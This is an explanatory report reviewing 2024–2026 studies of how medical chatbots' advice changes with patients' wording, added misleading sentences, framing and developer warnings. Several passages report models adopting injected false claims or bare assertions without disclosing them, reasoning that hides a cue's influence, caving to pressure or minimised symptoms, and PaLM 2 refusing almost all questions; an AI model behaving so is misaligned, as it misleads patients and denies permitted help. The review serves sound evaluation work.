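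The "remark that echoes an answer option" comes from Pan and colleagues. In one of their questions, the patient's brother compares the rhythm of his favourite song to "a holosystolic murmur at the left lower sternal border", which is also one of the possible answers.

### Questions written to invite bad answers

An audit in *BMJ Open* shows the problem with a test that has no neutral version. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots, on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts judged 49.6% of the replies problematic (30% "somewhat" and 19.6% "highly"), according to HealthDay (2026). A reply counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead someone who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

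According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers chose subjects prone to misinformation and wrote the questions to "strain" the chatbots towards bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have overstated how common such answers are. It is a legitimate way to look for weaknesses, but the finding that half the answers were problematic can't be generalised to all health questions.

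The audit can't show how much the wording contributed either. In an invented example, a chatbot gives bad answers to half of the questions worded like "Which supplements shrink tumours?", which assumes that some do. If it also gave bad answers to nearly as many neutral versions, such as "Do any supplements shrink tumours?", its main problem would be poor knowledge. If it gave almost no bad answers to the neutral versions, the false assumption would be the cause. Tiller's results are compatible with both explanations. Adding a neutral version of each question would have doubled the number of replies to rate but made the audit much more informative.

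Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic replies. These questions typically called for a list, while closed questions often had a single correct answer, so the difference could reflect the format, subject or slant of the question.

The chatbots were also old. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022. The results appeared in April 2026, 14 months after the test, and are a poor guide to how the chatbots' successors perform.

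### Small models compared with large ones

Small open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, are easy to test and often unstable. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) asked five of them 600 exam-type questions, each in five styles, at a temperature of zero. The consistency score was the share of the five answers that matched the most common one. Llama 3.2 scored between 0.77 and 0.81 on the three sets of questions, so about one answer in five differed from the most common one. Gemma 2 was more consistent, at 0.85 to 0.89, but less accurate. It gave the same wrong answer in all five styles on 77 of 200 licensing-exam questions.

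One prompt style used plain language, as a patient might. Another told the model to answer as a practising physician, which lowered Phi-3 Mini's accuracy by as much as 21.5 percentage points. Few patients would write that instruction, though a developer might. The models also had only ten tokens to answer, so they had no room to reason, and some replies contained no valid option.

*Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) tested somewhat larger models (12 to 20 billion parameters) with 21 everyday prompts that differed in politeness, punctuation, urgency and similar features. Each of six emergency cases unfolded in three stages. By the last stage, the model's first-choice action differed from its choice under the neutral prompt in 25% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the model and its general instructions. Recommended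 actions varied more than diagnoses, which matters because patients act on the recommendation.

These rates are higher than a patient's risk from a single message. Models carried earlier replies forward, so differences could build up. For Gemma 3 under the basic instructions, the rate rose from 4% at the first stage to 39% at the last. The eight possible actions included oxygen, antibiotics and intensive care, which a very ill patient may need together, so a different first choice doesn't necessarily mean different treatment. Harada also left some randomness in the replies and compared each variant with only one neutral reply from the same run, so the rates include changes due to chance. The study measured only stability and did not judge whether the actions were right.

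Larger models are often, but not always, steadier. *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* (2026) compared models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Going from 1.5 to 3 billion mainly improved accuracy, with smaller and less even gains in robustness. *MedPRESS* (2026) tested how models respond when a patient keeps pressing for something, and found that larger models were often more robust. However, two large models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, still gave way under repeated pressure, and some smaller models did about as well as larger ones.

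Compression also makes the models harder to compare. Shen and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model whose numbers had been rounded to save memory, and it lost only 1 of 39 right answers when the wording became colloquial. They argue that such a model looks stable because it extracts too little information to react to a change. It did extract few facts, but it also judged 37 of the 40 contradictory cases correctly, more than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, so a lack of information can't fully explain its stability on those cases.

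### Whether newer models have solved it

There is much less evidence on a model's age than on its size. Two 2026 studies offer some evidence that newer models are steadier. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested both models on 15 questions about bird flu taken from public discussion. Their answers stayed similar in meaning over 30 repeats and five reformulations. But the reformulations mainly changed how the models were told to reason, and a score for similar meaning can miss a reversed conclusion if the rest of the text is similar.

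*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested different wordings of a safety instruction on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The original and one paraphrase each reduced the measured problem by 29.4 percentage points, and a second paraphrase reduced it by 28.1, so the wording hardly changed the average effect. Yet when the researchers sampled replies five times at a temperature of 0.8, all five received the same label in only 68% of cases. A developer could reasonably call the instruction robust even though individual users still got different answers. The test also varied only the developer's instruction, so it didn't measure how these models react to a patient's wording.

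A search for wording tests on models released in the second half of 2026 found none that kept the medical facts fixed and changed only how a patient described them. The closest was *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a November audit of 41 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6. The researchers wrote 19 mental health cases in three voices: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, and a person describing themselves. They sent each prompt three times.

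The voice of the question made a large difference to how often the models suggested a drug without being asked about medication. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When the question simply asked what they would recommend, models suggested it in 92% of replies to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. When the question was specifically about medication, the figures were much closer, at 91%, 83% and 79%.

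This test does not isolate the effect of wording. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a disorder, while the patient's version did so in only seven. The patient's version also had spelling mistakes and run-on sentences. Missing information is unlikely to explain the whole gap for the drug, though, because 20 of the models never suggested it to patients in open answers but still rated it highly when given a list of treatments for the same cases. Their ratings were about the same for patients (+2.2 on a scale from −3 to +3) as for clinicians (+2.0).

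Leaving out the stimulant may be sensible, since a patient needs to see a prescriber before taking one, but it may also keep someone from learning that an approved drug exists. Flathers and colleagues don't say which is better.

Newer models did not consistently treat the three voices more alike. Gemini 2.5 Flash advised seeing a professional in 84% of replies to clinicians and 98% of replies to patients, a gap of 14 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 54% and 93%, a gap of 39 points. OpenAI's gap narrowed slightly, from 33 points with GPT-4.1 to 28 with GPT-5.6 Sol. A wider gap could be an improvement, because a psychiatrist gains little from advice to consult a professional. These results show that recent models still respond to who seems to be asking, but not whether they would change their advice because a patient wrote "tummy" instead of "stomach".

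### Ordinary changes and the models people use

The objection is weakest against tests that made one ordinary change and did not search for failures. In the physician comparison by Gourabathina and colleagues, expressive language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by ten points. In Yun's framing experiment, all eight models gave contradictory answers more often when the framing was reversed. These effects are far smaller than 94%, but they come from changes that people make without thinking.

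Not everyone uses the best model available, either. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) collected its data when GPT-5.3 Instant was the default for all ChatGPT account holders and GPT-5.4 was available to paying subscribers. Clinics with poor internet access or strict privacy rules may choose a small model that runs on their own computers, and the weaknesses that Hariprasad and Harada found would matter there even if the leading models did not share them.

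Testing the right model may not be enough either, because researchers usually send questions through a programming interface instead of the app the public uses. *Challenges of Auditing* compared the two by sending 50 patient questions through each three times. The app can add other material to the prompt, so a failure rate measured through the programming interface could be too high or too low for someone typing the same question into the app.

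## What a user can notice

A user sees only their own message, the reply and perhaps a list of sources, so it is hard to notice when slightly different wording would have changed the advice. The volunteer whom GPT-4o told to rest in a dark room could not know that a similar message had led to advice to call an ambulance.

Users know when they add a friend's opinion to a prompt or play down a symptom, and they might suspect that these words matter. They make other changes without noticing, such as putting a question in the negative, typing in lower case or leaving out a fact they don't know is important. Developers and software also add text, such as worked examples and retrieved web pages, and much of it never appears on the user's screen.

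Even people who play down a symptom on purpose may not realise that doing so can change the advice they get. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma in more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation. All three were prone to giving less urgent advice after remarks such as "literally just a tiny amount" or "it's basically stopped". Some of these remarks are medically relevant, since a symptom that has stopped may be less urgent. The paper argues that user feedback is unlikely to expose the errors, because someone who has just minimised a symptom will find a calming reply helpful. This is plausible, but the paper infers it from earlier research on flattering replies, and the users in its own test were simulated.

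### One sentence that points to a wrong answer

The most detailed evidence on what a reply reveals comes from exam questions with one misleading sentence added. The questions come from *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which pairs 10,932 medical questions with 48,889 false statements. Each statement supports a particular wrong option, for example by changing a numerical threshold, inventing an exception to a rule or reinterpreting a finding in the case. Some name no source, some report what the patient believes, and others cite an authority such as a guideline.

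A language model wrote the added statements, and a panel of clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 of the items. The panel judged that the original answer was still correct in 84.3% of them. In the other 15.7%, a changed answer might have been justified.

One false statement lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0% across 11 model configurations, and 51.5% of the right answers became wrong. Models that scored well on the original questions could still be misled. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, scored 83.5% on the original questions, but 65.0% of its right answers then became wrong, compared with 36.1% for GPT-5.4, which had scored 81.3%.

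The average loss was only 18.7% when the prompt also contained a true statement for the right option and false ones for all the others. Such a prompt is somewhat closer to a web search that returns several pages, although a real search may not return a correct page.

The panel also rated 89 replies for harm. In 34 of them (38.2%), the model accepted the false statement and gave a wrong answer that could cause serious harm. The share across all replies is probably lower, because 84% of the reviewed replies were wrong, compared with 62% in the main test.

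Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used 8,627 of these questions to compare invented evidence with a bare assertion. In one example, the invented evidence is that new guidelines have cut the minimum duration of mania to five days, so bipolar I disorder fits best, and the matching assertion is "The clinical guideline states that the correct answer is B." The researchers added one such sentence after the answer options and changed nothing else. They also tested true versions of both sentences and a version with no added sentence. R1-14B (a small open model from DeepSeek), gpt-oss-120b (a larger open model from OpenAI) and GPT-5.4 each answered every version once.

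The table shows *uptake*, which is how often a model gives the answer that a cue points to. Here the cue always points to a wrong option.

| Model | No added sentence | Invented evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 65.3% when an added sentence gave invented evidence for a wrong option, and to 44.0% when the sentence merely asserted that the option was correct. Chance explains little of this effect, at least for R1-14B. When the researchers repeated 444 questions that R1-14B had first answered correctly, it switched to that wrong option 5.2% of the time without an added sentence, 69.4% with invented evidence and 86.0% with an assertion.

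The assertion had more effect than the evidence even though it gave no reasons, possibly because a model can compare an invented fact with what it has learned, while a bare assertion contains no facts to check. The exam format probably matters too. At the end of a multiple-choice question, "The correct answer is D" looks like an answer key, and a model could reasonably treat it as one. Patients don't write such sentences, so 49% is a poor estimate of how often GPT-5.4 would be misled in an ordinary conversation. A web page that ends with "this treatment does not work" is a more realistic equivalent.

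The size of the effect also depends on the details of the test. Zhou and colleagues found that invented evidence flipped 36.1% of GPT-5.4's right answers, but Linzmayer and Elhadad found only 19.3%. The later test left out two of the five sets of questions and worded the prompt differently. About 7% of its questions also refer to an image that the models never received, and this may have made them more likely to accept a hint.

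### Who the sentence seems to come from

The assertion's effect depended heavily on its supposed source. It raised GPT-5.4's uptake by 71 percentage points when attributed to an authority, 53 when no source was named and only four when attributed to the patient. The other two models also gave much less weight to assertions attributed to the patient. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with invented evidence, which flipped 69.5% of right answers when attributed to an authority, 65.2% with no source and 18.5% when presented as the patient's belief.

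The small effect on GPT-5.4 is fairly reassuring for people who mention their own mistaken theory, but it may not carry over to ordinary messages. The test used the third-person sentence "The patient states that the correct answer is A", while a user is more likely to write "I think it's just a migraine". In the ChatGPT Health test, a friend's or relative's remark did change the advice in borderline cases.

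The pattern is less reassuring for text that users did not write, such as retrieved pages and developers' instructions. This text is more likely to sound official than a patient's hunch, and users have less chance to read it.

### Whether the reply mentions the sentence

Linzmayer and Elhadad also measured *disclosure*, or whether the answer mentions the cue in the prompt. They used 1,153 questions in which the added sentence named no source. GPT-4.1 judged the replies, and its judgments matched a human annotator's on 97 of 100 sampled texts.

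The table shows how often the visible reply didn't mention the sentence, and what share of those replies gave the wrong answer the sentence pointed to. Multiplying the two gives the share of all replies in which the sentence led to the wrong answer but wasn't mentioned.

| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Invented evidence** | | | |
| Reply does not mention it | 10% | 54% | 52% |
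| Of those, gave the wrong answer | 9% | 15% | 2% |
| Both, as a share of all replies | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| **Bare assertion** | | | |
| Reply does not mention it | 73% | 93% | 87% |
| Of those, gave the wrong answer | 88% | 72% | 61% |
| Both, as a share of all replies | 64% | 67% | 53% |

When the prompt simply asserted a wrong answer, about half of GPT-5.4's replies gave that answer without mentioning the suggestion. A user who had not seen the full prompt could not tell where the answer came from.

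Invented evidence looks like much less of a problem in the table, but a user might not recognise it in the reply. The researchers counted any reply that repeated the false claim as disclosing it, even if the model presented the claim as its own knowledge. A reply that stated the invented five-day rule for mania as fact would therefore count. A psychiatrist might spot the mistake, but most patients would take the rule for medical knowledge.

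Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. For the two open models, 81% to 98% of these texts included a mention of the added sentence, so a user who read them would often see it mentioned. OpenAI does not release GPT-5.4's full reasoning.

Users may not be able to tell what caused a model's answer even if they read its full reasoning. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 cases in which R1-14B had given the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion in its reasoning. They cut each text short at several points, placed the beginning after the same question without the added sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. When the added sentence had contained invented evidence, a median of the first 35% of the text was enough for at least half of the new endings to reach the wrong answer. When it had been an assertion, the median was 72%. The reused text led to the wrong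 answer even though it never mentioned the added sentence. This result covers selected cases from one small model, and the researchers didn't compare them with ordinary reasoning, in which a model may also settle on its answer late in the text.

### People using chatbots in the Oxford trial

The Oxford trial that produced the two headache messages is better evidence of how people interpret a reply than these tests, which only show what the reply contains. According to the University of Oxford, the trial's 1,298 participants were selected to represent the demographics of the UK adult population. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use any other resource, and most of the control group used a search engine. One scenario was about a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to name a likely condition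 and choose what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital.

*AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* (The Decoder) gives each model's results when it received the scenarios directly, and *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* (Scimex) gives the figures for people using chatbots.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
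| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the three | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases and chose next steps at least as well as the chatbot users did. Mahdi told Science News that the difference in naming conditions was statistically meaningful.

When people used the models, the success rate for naming the condition was at least 60 percentage points lower than when the models worked alone, but the rate for choosing the next step was only about 12 points lower. The models alone chose the wrong step in about 44% of cases, so many people would still have received bad advice even if they and the models had communicated perfectly.

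The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information. In one case, Command R+ missed gallstones after the participant left out where the pain was. The models also sometimes gave misleading information.

*Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025) reports that the chatbot often suggested the right diagnosis at some point, but by the end of the conversation the person no longer considered it a real possibility. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, and people adopted about 1.3, of which about a third were correct. The Oxford researchers say the replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, and users struggled to tell them apart. If people cannot reliably pick out the right diagnosis when it is on the screen, they are unlikely to notice that a different wording would have produced it.

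The trial did not test this directly, because participants never saw replies to two wordings of the same case. They were also acting out a script. Someone with real gallstones would know where it hurts, although pain and fear might make them read less carefully. The models date from 2024, and the researchers used them without the general instructions that a company adds in its own app.

A larger study, *SymptomAI* (2026), randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a symptom assistant. It tested whether follow-up questions improve the list of possible diagnoses. A better list would help, but the Oxford result suggests that researchers also need to measure what people do with it.

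### How often people check the answer

People who doubt an answer can check it elsewhere, but the little evidence there is suggests that many do not. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited through the research platform Prolific, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked what they read, and 30 had followed the advice. Both shares were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. People may check chatbots less often partly because they act on the advice less often.

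The survey included so few chatbot users that the true share who cross-check could plausibly be from 11% to 30%, even if the sample were representative. The published percentages (19.4% and 48.4%) fit 62 respondents better than 63, so one person may not have answered.

In a larger survey from early 2026, KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, asked about a different kind of check and found a higher figure. Of the adults who had used AI for advice about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor. Many users said a major reason for using AI was to look something up *before* deciding whether to see a doctor, and some of them would have gone anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many went to verify the answer. A later visit also does little for someone whom the chatbot has wrongly told to wait during an emergency.

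Most users are confident and satisfied. In a separate poll in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 69% of people who use AI for health information at least monthly were confident that they could tell true information from false, compared with 51% of those who use it less often or never. Kikuchi and colleagues found that only 5% of Americans who use chatbots for health considered the information unhelpful. These figures are compatible with good advice, but users see only the reply they received, and they would probably give similar answers if the advice had been bad and they hadn't noticed.

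### Whether people can tell a bad answer by reading it

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether people's confidence is justified. They took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients and had GPT-3, a much older model, answer them too. Four physicians rated its answers for accuracy. The researchers then selected 30 accurate AI answers, 30 less accurate ones and 30 answers by doctors, and showed each participant ten at random.

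In one experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time. In another, 96 people judged answers without knowing who had written them:

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, by AI | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Less accurate, by AI | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| By a doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

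People accepted less accurate answers almost as readily as accurate ones. The physicians had rated 44% of GPT-3's 150 answers less accurate. Suppose that a reader sees the same mix, accepts 95% of the accurate answers and 87% of the others. The share of less accurate answers among those the reader accepts is then

(0.44 × 0.87) / (0.44 × 0.87 + 0.56 × 0.95) = 0.42

Reading the answers critically would lower the share of poor ones from 44% to only 42%. Users would reject few answers, but they would choose them better, since about two thirds of the rejected answers would be among the less accurate ones.

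The experiment probably somewhat understates how well readers can judge answers. An answer counted as less accurate if most of the physicians' ratings were "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers were doubtful or incomplete rather than wrong. The participants had not asked the questions, and their own health was not at stake. The answers were only about 40 words long, so readers had little information to judge them by. Today's chatbots write longer replies and make fewer mistakes, but the extra length may make the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

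Medical training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), whose title states its result, tested 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. They made 736 paired decisions without knowing that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong.

### Size of the effect and visibility to the user

The table compares changes covered so far by how much they affect the answer and how visible they are to the user. Cells marked **D** rest on direct evidence, and cells marked **I** are inferences. Most visibility cells are inferences because wording tests rarely include users. The effects can't be ranked precisely because they were measured on different scales and in different models. For the last three changes, the third column assumes the text came from a developer or a software tool.

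| Change | Effect in tests | Can the user see what changed? | Does the reply reveal the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Decisions about home care flipped 7 points more often than on a repeat (**D**) | Yes, on rereading (**I**) | Probably not (**I**) |
| Colourful or frightened tone | Decisions about home care flipped 13 points more often; GPT-4o lost 10 points of accuracy in another test (**D**) | Yes, but it may not seem important (**I**) | Probably not (**I**) |
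| Negative framing | Conclusions agreed about 4 points less often (**D**) | Yes, but few people would suspect it (**I**) | Hardly: the text and citations stay similar (**D**) |
| A friend's or relative's opinion | Advice changed 10 points more often in borderline cases (**D**) | Yes (**I**) | Unknown |
| A false assumption in the question | GPT-5 failed to deal with 9% of those about drugs; older models missed at least 70% of those about cancer (**D**) | The words, but not the mistake (**I**) | Sometimes, but the correction can be very short (**D**) |
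| A missing symptom | Probably large, but not measured separately (**I**) | Often not: people did not know what to mention (**D**) | Only if the chatbot asks about it (**I**) |
| Examples with answers | A small medical model lost 12 points on exam questions (**D**); the effect on health advice is unknown | Usually not (**I**) | Probably not (**I**) |
| A misleading web page | GPT-5's correct answers fell from 82% to 43% (**D**) | Only if the app shows the page and the user opens it (**I**) | Unknown |
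| A bare assertion of a wrong answer | GPT-5.4's uptake rose by 53 points with no source and 71 with an authority (**D**) | Usually not (**I**) | Not in 87% of replies when it named no source (**D**) |

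## What reduces the sensitivity, and at what cost

Users can rarely see that their wording has changed an answer, so the most useful remedies don't rely on them to notice. Users can still improve their messages. Developers can add instructions or have the chatbot ask questions, and the companies that make the models can train them to answer a reworded question the same way. Most of the remedies that worked in tests also made something else worse.

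### Asking like a doctor

A user might try to write as a doctor would, stating the facts and leaving out the worry, the guesses and the life story. In *Green Shielding* (April 2026), Li and colleagues tested how this affects the answer. They first ran a pilot in which GPT-4.1-mini answered 949 diagnosis questions from a medical exam without seeing the answer options. They made one change at a time and counted how many answers went from right to wrong or wrong to right.

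| Change to the exam question | Answers whose correctness changed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 59.9% |
| User rejects the model's earlier answer | 31.6% | 49.2% |
| Symptom history removed | 27.3% | 38.0% |
| Case retold in the first person | 15.2% | 59.6% |
| Test results and vital signs removed | 14.6% | 51.3% |
| Worry and urgency added | 13.6% | 58.7% |

The first-person result could be mostly chance. Accuracy hardly changed, so nearly as many answers became right as became wrong. Li and colleagues sampled the replies at a temperature of 0.7, and they neither report nor subtract how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. If the model had a 50% chance of answering correctly on three in ten questions, and was always right or always wrong on each of the others, the correctness of 15% of its answers would change on an exact repeat. The result for the worried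 tone could also be mostly chance, for the same reason.

Accuracy fell by almost 11 points when the user stated a contrary belief, a drop that chance can't explain so easily. In the published example, the user writes "I think the answer should not be acute myelogenous leukemia", which was the correct diagnosis. But the model's first answer was wrong for four questions in ten, so objecting to it was sometimes right. About 21 in every 100 answers changed from right to wrong, and 10 changed from wrong to right.

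Removing test results changed about as many answers as the first-person wording did, but it lowered accuracy by nearly nine points because most of the changes were for the worse. Removing the symptom history lowered accuracy by 22 points. The pilot's most practical result for users is that mentioning when the symptoms began and how they have changed matters far more than avoiding the word "I".

The main study used 2,697 messages that patients sent to an online consultation service. A language model rewrote each message as a short, neutral case description, and five models answered both versions five times. Li and colleagues compared the diagnoses in each reply with reference lists of plausible, highly likely and dangerous conditions. *Plausibility* is the share of the model's diagnoses that appear on the plausible list. *Coverage* is the share of a reference list that the model named. Each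 cell gives the result for the original message, then for the rewrite.

| | Diagnoses per reply | Plausibility | Coverage of likely conditions | Coverage of dangerous conditions | Replies saying information is lacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.5, 3.8 | 84.4%, 86.6% | 64.0%, 51.2% | 32.6%, 26.6% | 63.9%, 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.5, 3.4 | 78.1%, 87.9% | 74.3%, 50.8% | 44.3%, 25.3% | 94.6%, 22.5% |
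| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.6, 3.6 | 82.6%, 84.2% | 67.9%, 54.5% | 34.0%, 28.5% | 59.2%, 14.3% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 4.6, 3.5 | 84.1%, 86.5% | 65.5%, 50.1% | 33.3%, 26.2% | 67.7%, 14.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7, 3.6 | 80.9%, 82.9% | 65.2%, 47.0% | 27.4%, 24.9% | 68.3%, 22.8% |
| Physicians (original only) | 2.2 | 83.4% | 41.3% | 16.7% | 45.3% |

The differences are too consistent to be due to chance. For GPT-5-mini, the averages imply that rewriting reduced plausible diagnoses from roughly 5.8 to 3.0 per message, and implausible ones from roughly 1.6 to 0.4. Rewriting therefore removed more plausible diagnoses than implausible ones.

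The last column may matter more to a patient than the length of the list. The rewrites were supposed to keep every clinical fact, yet the models became much less likely to respond that they lacked the information for a diagnosis. The share of diagnoses with unsupported claims about the patient also rose, from 24–48% to 70–77%. By these figures, the models seem less cautious after the rewriting, although Li and colleagues describe their behaviour as more cautious.

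The rewrites changed the patient's question as well as making the language neutral, and the new question may explain part of the effect. Every rewrite had to end with "What is the most likely diagnosis?", and the instructions forbade asking for a list. A patient who had written "what could this be?" was now asking for a single answer, so a model would reasonably name fewer conditions. Rewriting only the tone also moved the results in the same general direction, so the new question may not explain the whole effect. Testing a version that kept the patient's own question would separate the two effects.

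The reference lists are another weak point, because three other language models made them by majority vote. Two clinicians checked the lists for 50 messages. In 10 of the 50, both thought that at least one dangerous condition was missing, and in 28 at least one of them did. The dangerous conditions they added overlapped only about once in the 50 messages. Coverage of dangerous conditions is therefore a rough measure. The physicians also score lowest on it, perhaps because they left out conditions they considered too unlikely to mention, or because lists made by models favour the long answers that models give.

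### Advice for users

The evidence supports giving the facts in full without removing everything personal. A user who pastes in a tidy clinical summary and asks for the most likely diagnosis will probably get a shorter answer that omits more of the dangerous possibilities. Someone deciding whether to go to hospital can ask directly which serious conditions could cause the symptoms. Li and colleagues did not test this question from patients, but it is reasonable to infer from a test of developer instructions, described below, that it would help.

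It should also help if users leave out their own theory, at least until the chatbot has given its first answer. This doesn't apply to opinions that carry information, such as a doctor's earlier diagnosis.

Another suggestion is to ask the question both ways, "does it work?" and "does it not work?", in separate conversations. The evidence for this is indirect. In Yun's framing experiment, answers to repeats of the same question disagreed about 85% as often as answers to opposite framings. Repeating the question would therefore expose most of the conflicts that reversing it would. Either method can reveal an unstable answer, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. Gemma 2, for example, made consistent errors in Hariprasad's test.

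Asking twice also leaves the user with two answers and no way to choose between them. When the answers differ on urgency, acting on the more urgent one is safer but leads to some unnecessary visits. Few people are likely to ask twice, since few chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's survey had cross-checked the answers they received.

### Warnings in the developer's instructions

A developer can reach every user by adding a warning once to the chatbot's hidden instructions. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested such a warning in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, using 300 short medical cases that each contained one invented detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or disease. They counted an error whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*,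 the warning was a one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate.

Across six models, the warning lowered the average error rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o's rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, which would be expected if the models accepted the false detail consistently rather than by chance. One of the researchers told Mount Sinai that the warning cut errors nearly in half, but the average fell by a third and GPT-4o's rate by more than half.

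The warning worked even better on a newer model. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs without a warning, more often than GPT-4o, but in only 7.67% with one. The model could evidently avoid this error but usually didn't without the warning. Sambara's group saw a similar gap when it pointed out patients' false beliefs to the models.

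Every case in the 2025 test of six models contained an invented term, so the test could not measure how often a warning makes a model doubt something real. If a warning about possible errors leads a chatbot to question a real but rare disease or an unfamiliar test result, it could harm the patient. A fair test would include real but obscure terms alongside the invented ones.

More recent evidence also shows a benefit, but a smaller one. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Mount Sinai-led experiment with 20 models and prepared clinical instructions. Brief safety reminders improved 19 of the models and lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, so about three fifths of those choices remained.

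In *Green Shielding*, Li and colleagues told models to consider dangerous conditions and include them in their diagnosis lists. Coverage of these conditions rose, but GPT-4.1-mini's average list grew from 3.76 to 8.42 diagnoses on the neutral rewrites. The researchers considered lists of that length much less useful and dropped the instruction. A worried parent might prefer the longer list, but seeing eight possible diseases could also frighten someone whose child has a cold.

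These experiments show that a warning can reduce the influence of false or dangerous content. None of them measured whether a warning makes answers more consistent across rewordings, which is a related but separate problem.

### An early attempt with worked examples

Developers can also show a model an example of how misleading wording leads to a wrong answer. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, added a misleading sentence to 1,273 exam questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. They tried three remedies: a warning about the bias, an example of a wrong answer caused by the bias, and that example together with a correct one.

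GPT-4 benefited most. It scored 72.7% on the unaltered questions and 62.7% when an added sentence presented a wrong option as doctors' most common diagnosis. A warning raised the score to 72.0%. When the added sentence was about a recent similar patient, one bad example raised accuracy from 67.9% to 74.2%. That is higher than GPT-4's score on the unaltered questions, so the example may have helped with the exam in general and not only with the bias.

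The other models gained less, and the examples caused new failures. Google's PaLM 2 declined to answer 94.4% of the questions when the prompt contained one example and 99.5% when it contained two. Llama 2 and a small medical model more often gave nonsensical replies or none at all. All of these models are obsolete, but developers would still struggle to use this method, because the researchers matched the warnings and examples to the bias they had just added. A developer doesn't know in advance whether the next user will mention a colleague's opinion, a recent case or a home remedy.

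### Asking a question before answering

When a patient leaves out a fact, the chatbot has to ask for it, because better instructions can't recover it. Li and colleagues conclude that for many messages in their study, the chatbot would have done better to ask a clarifying question or say it had too little information than to list diagnoses. Their results also suggest a danger in automatically rewriting messages in neutral prose. If such prose makes a model less likely to detect that something is missing, it may also make the model less likely to ask.

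Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, tested when a question is worth the user's time. Their task was to correct health misinformation in short conversations. They trained small models to ask another question only if

*R*(later) − *R*(now) > *c* × *n*

where *R*(now) is the quality of a reply given immediately, *R*(later) is the expected quality after asking, *n* is the number of questions asked so far and *c* is the cost assigned to each. Every further question therefore has to promise a larger improvement than the last.

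On the main dataset, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.57 for quality when it replied immediately, 0.71 when it asked a fixed series of questions, and 0.72 when a trained rule decided when to ask. Asking questions therefore improved quality considerably, while the trained rule mainly shortened the conversation, from 5 turns to an average of 3.6.

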